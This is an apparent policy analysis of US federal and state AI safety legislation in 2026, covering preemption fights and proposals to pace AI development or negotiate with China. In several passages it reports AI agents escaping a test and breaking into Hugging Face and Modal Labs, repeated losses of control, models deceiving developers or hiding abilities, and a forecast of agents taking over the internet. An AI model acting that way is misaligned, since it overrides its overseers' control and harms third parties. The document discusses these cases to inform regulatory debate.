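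Companies that ask for regulation can ask for less of it once there is a text to negotiate. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating among legislators. The draft was a retreat from the company's June proposal. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than FRONTIER and thought it might make preventing a dangerous release legally harder than before.

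### Three proposals at the end of the year

Members of Congress put forward stronger bills after the election. On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act ahead of the full text, according to Targeted News Service. The same day, Democrats Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia and Republican Celeste Maloy of Utah released an outline of the SAFE AI Act. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares all three.

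| | Revised FRONTIER Act | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan (D) | Jacobs (D), Beyer (D), Maloy (R) | Schiff (D) |
| Who tests | Independent verifiers | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verifiers |
| Condition for release | No binding federal safety standard | Models meet government standards | Government approves each advanced model first |
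| Power to block | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Status in early December | Summary published | Discussion draft | Introduced |

All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws. The July version of FRONTIER would have given companies relief from some of those laws in return for the new duties, and it had three Republican sponsors. By December, the revised version had no Republican sponsors. Trahan was still talking to Obernolte, who had not formally joined the new bill.

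SAFE would involve the government most deeply in the laboratories' work. Government evaluators would test models before a company released them or used them internally. Testing before internal use matters for loss of control because a model can escape before it has any customers. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models took against other people, and officials could limit how fast capabilities grow. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs talked about models that escape from tests and hack other companies, while Maloy said more mildly that companies ought to show they had "done their homework". A bill may need to fit both descriptions to attract a second Republican.

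Most of SAFE's requirements would take effect 18 months after it was signed into law, though the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. If it were signed in January 2027, the evaluators would have to wait until July 2028.

MONITOR would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and would have independent verifiers do the testing. Schiff (2026) had praised the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies in September, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*. The licence would in effect formalise what the Trump administration was already doing, as Hashim and colleagues note, even though it sounds like the most radical of the three ideas. On 8 July, for example, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch of GPT-5.6, as the Center for American Progress recounts. Under MONITOR,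 a developer would at least know that it needed permission and which law required it.

All of these proposals will have to be reintroduced, because the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 and its unpassed bills expire with it. Democrats will control the next Congress, which should help a bill get out of committee, but they will still need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto.

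### Do hawks accept tests for misalignment?

A model is misaligned if it pursues aims its developers did not intend, which is the usual route to loss of control. Some evidence supports the common view that hawks will accept tests for cyber and weapons risks but not for misalignment. The June order covers models based only on their hacking abilities, and the Romney–Reed bill was about weapons. According to Developments Today, the conservative letter listed cyberattacks, infrastructure, finance, elections, biosecurity and military operations as areas of danger, but not a model escaping its developer's control.

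The later bills contradict the strong form of this view. FRONTIER's three Republican sponsors put a model "evading control" in the same definition of catastrophic risk as help with a nuclear weapon, and either could lead to an emergency order. Developers would also have to report a model that deceived them to get around their controls, if the deception happened outside a test designed to provoke it and showed that catastrophic risk had materially increased. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Moran of the Select Committee co-sponsored, has similar triggers.

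Hawley is the strongest counter-example. In 2025 he proposed cutting off American trade in AI with China, a harder line than most hawks take. Later that year he included loss of control in a mandatory testing bill, ten months before the breach, so he cannot have been reacting to it. The Foundation for American Innovation also works on tightening export controls, yet King wants FRONTIER to cover more models and developers than its sponsors proposed.

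But some Republicans who support testing may not be security hawks. Obernolte, Franklin and Maloy mostly defended their bills as clear rules for industry, and nothing in those statements suggests that they judge AI policy primarily by rivalry with China. Hawley is an economic populist with a long record of fighting technology companies, which could explain his bill without any concern about China. Moolenaar, Mast and Banks, who led the fight over Nvidia's chips, introduced none of these testing bills. They may oppose misalignment tests, or they may have been too busy with chips. On this evidence, the hawks have not rejected tests for loss of control, but their most influential members have not worked to get them.

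The type of incident also matters. Houchin and Hawley both talked about AI systems breaking into places where they did not belong. A break-in is easy to treat as a security problem because it looks like a cyberattack, even if no human ordered it. A model that hid its abilities from its developer could be more dangerous, but there would be no victim to report it and much less to cite in a letter asking for a vote.

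## Transparency laws in the states and the fight over preemption

By December 2026 California, New York and Illinois had required AI developers to publish safety plans, but Congress had not. States don't make foreign policy or control chip exports, so security hawks had little reason to take an interest in these laws. The laws give a rough idea of what safety advocates can pass on their own. But Democrats governed all three states, and their greater willingness to regulate may explain why the laws passed as much as the absence of hawks does.

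### California's two attempts

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the bill's three co-sponsors included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which later endorsed the Chip Security Act. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to write a safety protocol before training, be able to shut a model down, and submit to outside audits (California Senate Rules Committee, 2025). It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, and created a state board to supervise them.

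The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. Eight of California's members of Congress had written to him opposing it. One of them, Ro Khanna, now the senior Democrat on the Select Committee, told Mission Local in 2026 that he did not regret opposing it, because the federal government should do the regulating.

The *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) objected to rules based on a model's size and cost, since smaller models might be just as dangerous. Yet SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, also covers only developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, and its heaviest duties apply only to those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The main change from SB 1047 was in what developers had to do, so the duties probably mattered more to the veto than the thresholds did.

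California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for handling catastrophic risk and to send the state regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. Developers write their own frameworks, but the state can fine a developer up to $1 million for not following its framework. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law protects whistleblowers. It does not require audits or a shutdown capability, ban the release of dangerous models, or create an oversight board.

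The state senate passed SB 53 by 37 to 0 in May 2025, when it was still mainly a whistleblower bill. The Assembly passed the final version by 45 to 7. The bill's 48 listed supporters included AI safety groups, trade unions, the California Democratic Party and Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children and technology, but no defence or foreign-policy think tanks. Eight business groups were listed as opponents, and the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, also complained that the bill covered "highly abstract risks, such as the evasion of human control".

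Less than a year later, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face. But a state official told a hearing in August 2026 that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, which covers only certain kinds of incident outside an evaluation. The public learned the details from OpenAI and from researchers it had let in on condition that they not examine how well the company had responded.

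Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the break-in. He had a stake in that claim, since he wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53 and was running for Congress at the time, but SB 1047's yearly audits would at least have let an outsider examine OpenAI's practices without relying on the company's goodwill. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, called for a stronger SB 53 after the break-in.

In November, California sued OpenAI under the state's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and has refused to give details. A reporting law meant to warn officials about loss of control should have alerted them to such incidents long before a lawsuit.

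SB 53 has been binding since January 2026, which puts it at the fourth stage of the ladder. California's justice department had warned that it could not do its part without about $2 million a year for eight staff. At the August hearing Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying.

### New York and Illinois

Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, and New York soon used it as one. The New York legislature had passed the RAISE Act, written by Assemblyman Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, in June 2025. That version barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set a maximum fine of $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after the sponsors agreed to bring it closer to California's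 law. The amendments removed the ban and cut the maximum fine to $3 million, but kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

Illinois followed with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. It copies most of the other two laws and adds a yearly audit by an independent third party. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the act and whether its internal controls work. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report. The act also lets the state charge developers for the cost of administering the law, which should spare Illinois the funding problem that California's justice department warned about.

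| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended | Illinois act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Vetoed, September 2024 | Signed, September 2025 | Signed, December 2025 | Signed, July 2026 |
| Safety plan | Before training | Published | Published | Published, from 2028 |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Outside audit | Yearly | None | None | Yearly, from 2028 |
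| Ban on releasing dangerous models | Yes | No | No | No |

Accounts differ on whether New York's law requires audits. Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, reports that it requires one, when a developer first becomes large enough to qualify. Levi and colleagues describe Illinois as the only one of the three states that requires audits.

The Illinois bill passed the state House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to MeriTalk, so the state's Republican legislators voted overwhelmingly for audits that Congress had not enacted. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill. TechNet, which represents technology executives, objected that auditors would have to make subjective judgements without national standards. That objection would be stronger if Illinois required auditors to judge whether a developer's safety plan is good enough,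 but it does not. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, who helped shape the bill, acknowledged that a developer could follow its plan perfectly and still release something risky.

### Security arguments in the state debates

Both supporters and opponents of SB 1047 appealed to national security. In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener (2024) told Representative Zoe Lofgren that the bill was about "severe and very tangible risks to national security and public safety", such as new pathogens and attacks on the power grid, and not about "Terminator" scenarios. He also quoted Susan Rice, a former national security adviser.

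Ten days later, OpenAI (2024) replied that if these were national-security risks, the federal government should handle them. It argued that states would compete with federal agencies for scarce experts and that a patchwork of state laws would weaken America's position against China. A year later, OpenAI (2025) asked Newsom in a letter to imagine California burdening its aerospace companies with regulation during the Space Race.

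The argument about expertise is a good reason not to have fifty states test whether models can help with biological weapons, but a much weaker reason to oppose publishing a safety plan, which an official can read without a security clearance. Two years later, Congress had still not passed the federal law that OpenAI preferred.

In Illinois, the bill's House sponsor mentioned an AI-assisted attack on a water utility and the dangers of Anthropic's Mythos. The law also directs incident reports to the state's emergency management and homeland security agency, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). But security arguments probably did not decide which bills passed. Wiener made them at length for SB 1047, but the bill failed. The later laws required less of developers, and the largest developers opposed them less or supported them.

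All three state laws count a model evading its developer's control as a catastrophic risk, while Trump's June order selects models for federal testing only by their hacking ability. State legislators kept loss of control in their laws without help from security hawks, but they gave up nearly every power to act on that risk before a model is released.

### From a ten-year ban to a three-year one

Technology companies and their allies in Washington wanted federal law to displace these state laws. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws as part of Trump's budget bill. The Senate can pass a budget bill with a simple majority, but under its Byrd rule any senator can object to provisions that have little to do with the budget. The Senate Commerce Committee, chaired by Ted Cruz, therefore rewrote the moratorium as a condition for receiving federal broadband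 money. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* quotes the law professor Gabriel Weil calling the new funding a "fig leaf".

Cruz then negotiated a five-year version of the moratorium with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. It exempted laws on child safety and on the use of artists' voices and likenesses, but critics pointed out that even exempted laws could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Blackburn withdrew her support, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 for her amendment to remove the moratorium.

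Supporters of preemption tried again that autumn with the defence bill for 2026. In November Trump publicly asked Congress to use it to create a single federal standard. Republican leaders in the House gave up on the defence bill in early December, when Steve Scalise, the majority leader, said they would look for another bill. The GAIN AI Act was also dropped from the defence bill, so neither the hawks' main chip proposal nor the industry's main request became law.

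Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 that directed the attorney general to create a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too burdensome. States with such laws could lose some of their broadband funding. The order also directed Trump's advisers to draft a federal law that would override state AI laws but leave those on child safety alone. In the order, Trump justified these measures by describing a race with America's adversaries.

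A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, and the order did little to discourage the states. Hochul signed the RAISE Act just over a week later, and Illinois passed its law the following summer. In February 2026, Wiener went to Washington and proposed SB 53 as a national standard, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

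The Great American AI Act of June 2026 offered more in return for preemption. It would have blocked only laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, and only for three years. Representative Lori Trahan's office said the act would "federalize" the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois, but Mollenkamp noted that the text did not distinguish federalizing a law from preempting it. A law on how a company offers a chatbot to children would probably have survived, but one that affected how the company trained the chatbot might not have, because many state laws, as FPF explains, do not separate development from use.

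For frontier safety alone, this was not obviously a bad trade. The draft gave developers 15 days to report incidents, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours, and its penalties may have been weaker. But it would have required audits twice a year to assess whether a developer's precautions were adequate, while Illinois auditors will check only compliance. The safety groups refused mainly because they wanted states to remain free to respond to dangers that Congress had not foreseen. Brad Carson of ARI said that the bill would turn the current floor into a "federal ceiling". ARI had started running advertisements against preemption in Trahan's home state that week.

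The two versions of the FRONTIER Act then moved away from preemption, but Stan reported that the Senate negotiators' September draft still had an override.

### Who stopped it

Conservative populists were the least expected opponents of the moratorium. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican congresswoman from Georgia, said she would not vote to take away states' rights, which she equated with voting for "the development of Skynet", the murderous AI in the Terminator films. Josh Hawley also wanted the provision removed. Stephen Bannon campaigned against preemption that summer and again in the autumn.

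State officials had an interest in keeping their powers, and Republicans in Congress found it hard to dismiss them as a liberal lobby. About half of the 260 state legislators who wrote to Congress were Republicans, and 17 Republican governors also asked for the moratorium's removal. Child-safety groups argued that the moratorium would stop states from protecting children from chatbots, and senators could easily explain that argument to voters at home.

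Safety advocates contributed staff, advertising and expertise, but the moratorium's other opponents might well have won without them. Among the developers, Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote a New York Times article opposing the moratorium.

Supporters of preemption seem to have understood which opponents mattered most. Cruz's compromise and Trump's order both made exceptions for child safety but not for catastrophic risk. A child-safety exception could split the opposition by satisfying parents' groups and leaving safety advocates to oppose preemption alone. It failed to win over Blackburn because it was too weak, but a better-drafted one might work.

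### Where the hawks stood

There is little sign that the leading hawks fought for preemption, even though "beat China" was the main argument for it. John Moolenaar and Brian Mast, who later led the House campaign for chip controls, voted for the budget bill that contained the moratorium, but so did nearly every House Republican, because it also contained Trump's tax cuts. Greene voted for the bill too, and later said she had not known the moratorium was in it. In its June 2026 letter, FDD Action asked for five measures against China, and preemption was not one of them.

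Hawley and Bannon are both hard on China and opposed preemption, though they mostly cited the interests of workers, families and states. Khanna, who opposed SB 1047 and wanted federal regulation instead, is the clearest case of a senior member of the Select Committee resisting a state safety law.

Some of the most vocal proponents of the China argument were also fighting the hawks over chips. David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, led the push for preemption while defending chip sales to China. Nvidia's Jensen Huang told reporters in December 2025 that state-by-state regulation would harm national security. Hawks who think these men are arming China have no particular reason to trust them about state AI laws, even if both men sincerely believe that America wins by selling its technology everywhere and regulating it lightly.

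A hawk would also need to believe that the state laws slow American developers down. That was at least arguable for SB 1047, which could have kept a model off the market. But publishing a safety plan costs a company with $500 million in revenue very little. OpenAI told Illinois legislators in April 2026 that the three states could help create "a de facto national direction of travel".

### What the 99 votes measured

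The 99–1 vote to remove the moratorium is a poor measure of opposition to preemption, because even supporters such as Cruz voted for removal. Republicans held 53 seats, so if every Democrat opposed the moratorium, four Republicans were enough to remove it. Once Blackburn had withdrawn from the compromise and defeat was certain, the moratorium's supporters had nothing to gain from voting to keep it, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina did. The vote shows that at least 51 senators wanted the moratorium removed, but not how many of the other 48 who voted for removal agreed with them or where hawks such as Jim Banks stood.

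The senators who did want the provision removed had no common plan for AI. Elizabeth Warren wanted tougher regulation of technology companies. Blackburn was worried about children and Nashville's musicians, and by 2026 had proposed a national AI framework of her own. Hawley introduced his bill to make testing compulsory in September 2025, nearly three months after the vote. They could all vote to delete the provision for their own reasons, but to pass a law on audits they would have had to agree on who does the auditing, what happens to a developer that fails, and whether states can require more. Such a law would normally also need 60 votes in the Senate, a majority in the House and Trump's signature.

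This is why the defeat of the moratorium did not lead to a federal safety law. Greene and Warren both opposed the moratorium in June 2025, but a senator who opposes preemption because they think Washington should leave the states alone may oppose a federal audit for the same reason. Safety advocates have done more to help this coalition fight preemption than it has done to advance their federal bills.

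Blocking preemption still had practical value because it left Illinois free to pass the audit requirement that Congress would not. But opponents of preemption have to keep blocking it. The first Illinois audits are not due until 2028, so if Congress overrides state laws in 2027, it could cancel the audits before any take place.

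## Slowdown and agreement with China

The state laws require developers to describe how they handle risk, but none requires them to delay. In the second half of 2026, the heads of several large AI companies asked for rules that would require delays. Such rules strain the alliance more than audits or published safety plans do, because a deliberate delay gives up part of America's lead over China. By early December, Congress had passed no such rules and Trump had rejected the idea, although he had agreed to talks with Beijing on AI risks.

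### Four ways to slow down

A pause temporarily stops laboratories from training stronger models. A waiting period delays using a new model to build its successor. A cap limits how fast capabilities may grow, whatever methods a laboratory uses. A treaty with China could contain any of these measures, or only a promise to test models and report accidents.

Suppose a laboratory finishes a much stronger model on 1 March. Under a pause, it could keep selling that model but could not train a better one. Under a 75-day waiting period, it could start on the next model immediately, but its engineers could not use the new model's help until 15 May. Under a cap, it could use the new model at once, but would have to hold back a successor that improved too much too soon.

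The waiting period targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI models do more and more of the research that produces stronger models. Each generation may then arrive sooner than the last. The delay gives outside testers time to examine a model before it helps develop a successor that might inherit its faults. It also disrupts research less than a pause would, since people and older models keep working.

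### The laboratories' requests

On 28 July, employees of the leading AI laboratories published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. The signers included senior executives (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They wanted governments to be able to slow this research later, but did not ask for a slowdown yet. OpenAI endorsed the statement as a company and said the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future" (Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

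A week earlier OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face breach, in which its agents also hacked a second company, Modal Labs. Sam Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Each laboratory might accept a delay that also bound its rivals, but one that slows down alone risks losing customers and investors to those that do not.

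In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that he had changed his mind about speed because AI had begun to accelerate its own development and the OpenAI agents had behaved like a fanatical team. He proposed that laboratories give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then try to reach an understanding with China.

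Amodei thought that calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. Current models are much better subjects, and he believed that another year or two of study could greatly reduce the risk. The four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

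Speaking in Ireland days after CEOs called for an AI slowdown, Trump rejected the idea, saying that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He blamed "negative forces" for predicting disasters (Duster, 2026, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*). At the end of the month, he signed the voluntary accord with six companies. Basu (2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

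On 30 November Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an outline for a federal law (Amodei, 2026). He rejected a general pause as infeasible and undesirable. His most specific proposal was a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps to build the next one. He also suggested that the government should be able to block training or releases, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026), which summarises an Axios report.

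Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes how Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait for itself and delayed the start of its next model's main training by at least six weeks. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, so investors evidently did not expect these steps to cost it much. A wait of 8 to 12 weeks instead of 14 days might worry them more.

The SAFE AI Act is the main proposal for a cap on how fast AI capabilities grow. Its outline would let officials require limits but would not set one itself.

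### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who still advises the White House, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". The criticism has some merit, because if every leading laboratory has to wait equally long, Anthropic keeps its place at the front. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) made a similar point from the opposite side of politics. Karpf agreed that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but he noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares, and he did not want the industry to police itself.

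But a waiting period would fall hardest on the companies with the strongest models, so it is an odd way to keep small rivals out. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei also opposed broad preemption of state laws and any weakening of companies' liability for harm. A company that wanted protection would normally ask for both. The weaker draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October is better evidence for Sacks's view than the November essay.

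Distrust of the industry is still a political obstacle, whatever Amodei's motives. Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, called this distrust the critical barrier, and it extends to safety advocates who used to work at AI labs. Companies also cannot easily agree among themselves to slow down. Amodei acknowledged that some coordination is legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.

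### The race argument

Hawks object to a slowdown because they think it would help China. At a Senate hearing in June, Jim Banks said that no contest mattered more for America's future than beating China in AI, because the leading nation would "command the high ground in military power" (Quaggin, 2026, *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America*). Trump went further in September, calling the push for a slowdown a conspiracy that helps China (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*). Leavy (2026) defended Trump's instinct in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

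The full argument has three premises:

1. China would not slow down in return.
2. Nobody could check whether it had.
3. A smaller lead would hurt America more than speed does.

**China's willingness.** Hsiao reports that Chinese state media called Amodei's September plan an American containment strategy. Less than two weeks later, Xi told Trump at the White House that their countries were responsible for keeping AI under human control, according to Moneycontrol Hindi's *'AI इंसानों के कंट्रोल में रहे'* (2026). China's government can want safe AI and still suspect that a limit on the speed of AI development, designed in San Francisco, would preserve America's lead.

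Chinese experts and officials have disagreed about whether to restrain AI development. *Panda vs. Eagle* (Brakel, 2024) lists Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner whom Xi has praised, among those who warned that reckless development could threaten humanity, and Yin Hejun, a science minister, among those who resisted restraint. Brakel, policy director at the Future of Life Institute, was arguing for cooperation but reported both sides.

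China has shown that it will regulate its own AI companies. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) explains that China requires them to register and test models, and has done so without dramatically slowing innovation. But the first of these rules were meant to control information online, so they are weak evidence that Beijing would hold back its most capable models.

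A short American wait does not require China to wait too. The Institute for Progress, an innovation policy think tank, estimates that Chinese models are about eight months behind American ones. China could not close that gap during a 90-day wait unless it advanced several times as fast as it does now. Chinese developers also copy some abilities from American models by distillation, so slower American progress would give them less to copy.

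How hard it would be to check China's compliance depends on what it promises. By 2030 a single training run could need 4 to 14 gigawatts of power, according to a projection that IFP cites. That is the output of at least four large nuclear reactors, and a data centre of that size would be hard to hide from satellites. A promise to observe a waiting period would be much harder to check, because a data centre that uses a model to design its successor looks the same from above as one that answers customers' questions.

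Reliable verification still seems far off, judging by IFP's own recommendations, which include prize competitions, hardware testbeds and the construction of one fully verifiable data centre. Even good technical checks would fail if a country had large undeclared data centres. IFP therefore wants intelligence agencies to find out where China's computing power is and what it is used for, much as they already track nuclear material.

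The hawks are right that nobody could verify a treaty on AI research today. But a waiting period that binds only American companies doesn't require inspectors in China. Evaluators embedded in the companies' laboratories could check compliance, as some banking supervisors work inside banks.

**The value of a lead.** A lead clearly matters in cyber defence. IFP expects that Chinese organisations will be able to widely deploy a model as capable as Mythos by the end of 2026, and American defenders can use the time until then to repair their software. It also estimates that AI's cyber capabilities double roughly every five months. At that rate, an eight-month lead gives a threefold advantage and a five-month lead a twofold one, so a 90-day wait that shortened an eight-month lead by the full 90 days would reduce America's advantage by about a third.

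It is much less clear that a small lead in AI models brings military dominance. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that America cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks which capabilities the lead covers and how long it would last. Military power also depends on factories, energy, alliances and logistics. He adds that if AI becomes strong enough to outweigh all of these, the United States might no longer control it.

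Moving fast also carries risks. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as misaligned as OpenAI's but more capable could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This is one man's forecast, and his company would benefit from a reputation for caution. But if he is even partly right, American models pose a danger that a longer lead over China would not remove.

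The race argument is therefore a strong objection to a long pause that only America observes, but a weak one to a single short delay. Most hawks have not had to choose between the two, because Trump rejected both at once.

### Spending a lead on caution

Repeated waits are harder to defend than a single one. Amodei's rule would apply again whenever a much stronger model was ready to help build the next, so the delays could add up. One possible answer for safety advocates is to use export controls to lengthen America's lead, then use some of the extra time for safety. If this works, hawks and advocates can both get what they want.

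IFP, which makes this argument in detail, estimates that America has about ten times as much AI computing power as China. The gap in chip production is much larger, at 50 to 100 times, because of American and allied controls on chipmaking machines. China makes up part of the difference by buying H200s, smuggling better chips, using foreign chip factories and renting computing power abroad. According to the White House, Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3, which IFP calls the best Chinese model, on advanced Nvidia chips it accessed through a cloud service in Thailand.

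IFP thinks tighter controls on chips and machines could increase America's computing advantage to well over a hundredfold and add several months to its lead. Stopping distillation could add about seven more months. In the best case, the lead might exceed two years.

The table shows how many waits would fit within each lead if every wait shortened the lead by the wait's full length, China never slowed down and America gained no time between waits. A month counts as 30 days.

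| American lead | Complete 60-day waits | Complete 90-day waits |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months, the current estimate | 4 | 2 |
| 15 months, if distillation stopped | 7 | 5 |
| 24 months, close to the best case | 12 | 8 |

A wait should actually shorten the lead by less, because it delays only the work that the new model would have sped up. But the longer leads are also uncertain. The figure for distillation comes from American industry, which wants protection from copying, and the gains that IFP lists reach two years only if tighter hardware controls contribute nine months. Even so, the controls could plausibly lengthen the lead enough for several waits that hawks would otherwise say there was no time for.

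Some hawks and AI lab leaders already agree on how to build the US lead. In *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (The Wall Street Journal, January 2025), Amodei and Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, argued for strong export controls alongside "proactive development efforts". Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic that December, told a Senate committee that access to chips and chipmaking tools was the most important controllable factor in whether China caught up.

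It is much harder to get agreement on using the lead to slow down for safety work. IFP writes that companies "could" move computing power from automated research to safety work once the lead was secure, but they could also use it to build the next model sooner. When the lead is short, hawks can say that America has no time to wait, and when it grows, they can say that the policy is working and that waiting would waste the lead.

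### What would bind the government

The chip bills do not require anyone to use the lead over China for safety, so a president can support them and oppose any delay without breaking a promise. The SAFE AI Act would not solve this problem, because officials could choose not to use its power to limit capability growth, and Trump would probably never order a cap.

A waiting period written into law would bind developers more firmly, because supporters of faster development would have to win a vote in Congress to change it. Congress could still repeal the law in a panic about China, and a broad national-security waiver would let a president cancel each waiting period. The chip bills' sponsors faced the same problem with waivers when they wrote a ban on Blackwell sales that nobody could waive.

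Congress could also tie the delay to the size of the lead. Under a hypothetical rule, a developer would have to wait 90 days if the best Chinese models were at least a year behind, 45 days if they were six months to a year behind, and not at all if they were closer. Hawks would know in advance that the delay could not use up the whole lead. But somebody would have to measure the gap, and a laboratory that wanted to move fast would have a strong incentive to exaggerate Chinese progress. The rule would also remove the safety delay when the race was closest.

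IFP proposes a trigger based on danger instead. Officials would specify which kinds of automated AI research were likely to pose severe risks. A laboratory that crossed that threshold would have incentives to move people and computing power into safety research or into wider use of its existing AI. Overall progress might still be much faster than today.

This design has a political advantage because hawks who doubt that AI will soon automate its own improvement give up little by agreeing to a threshold they never expect anyone to reach. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act could supply some of the measurements needed. But IFP asks for incentives rather than orders, and incentives may not be enough for a laboratory that believes it is months from winning. Thresholds are also easy to raise when someone is about to cross them.

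An agreement with China might bind Washington more than a domestic law could, because Beijing could respond to a breach by speeding up its own AI development. China would first have to detect the breach, so the verification problem would remain.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

Trump and Xi discussed AI at two summits in 2026. After they met in Beijing in May, their governments agreed to set up an official dialogue on AI. On 23 September, the day before Xi's visit to the White House, 17 senators, including Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, asked Trump to go further and seek a formal agreement. According to the committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*, the agreement would cover standards for developing, testing and using frontier models, with technological verification of its terms.

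At the second summit, the United States and China agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The dialogue's next meeting is due by November. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had focused on the channel in talks before the summit. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Neither government promised to slow down, test models or accept inspections.

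The channel could still prevent a disaster. If an American model escaped and broke into a Chinese bank, Chinese officials might mistake it for a deliberate attack, and a prompt call from Washington could stop them from retaliating. But when the White House announced the channel, it was unclear what each side would tell the other or which incidents would justify using it, including whether one like the Hugging Face breach would qualify.

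Sheehan, who studies China's AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, had thought since July that binding agreements were probably out of reach. He recommended "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces risk for its own reasons and shares some methods. His example is a technique that makes a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, which America should probably want even its adversaries to adopt. This approach does not require trusting Beijing, so hawks could accept it more easily than a treaty, but it would not make either country slow down.

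Sheehan also warns against letting China offer safety measures in exchange for looser chip controls, because a government that treats safety as a concession will do it badly. Most hawks would agree. But IFP hopes that a longer lead will give America leverage in negotiations, and an obvious way to use it would be to offer China more chips. Writing the controls into law makes it harder for a president to weaken them, including in exchange for a Chinese commitment to restraint. Safety advocates who want both strict controls and a treaty will need something else to offer Beijing, such as equal limits on American laboratories.

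### The security case for restraint

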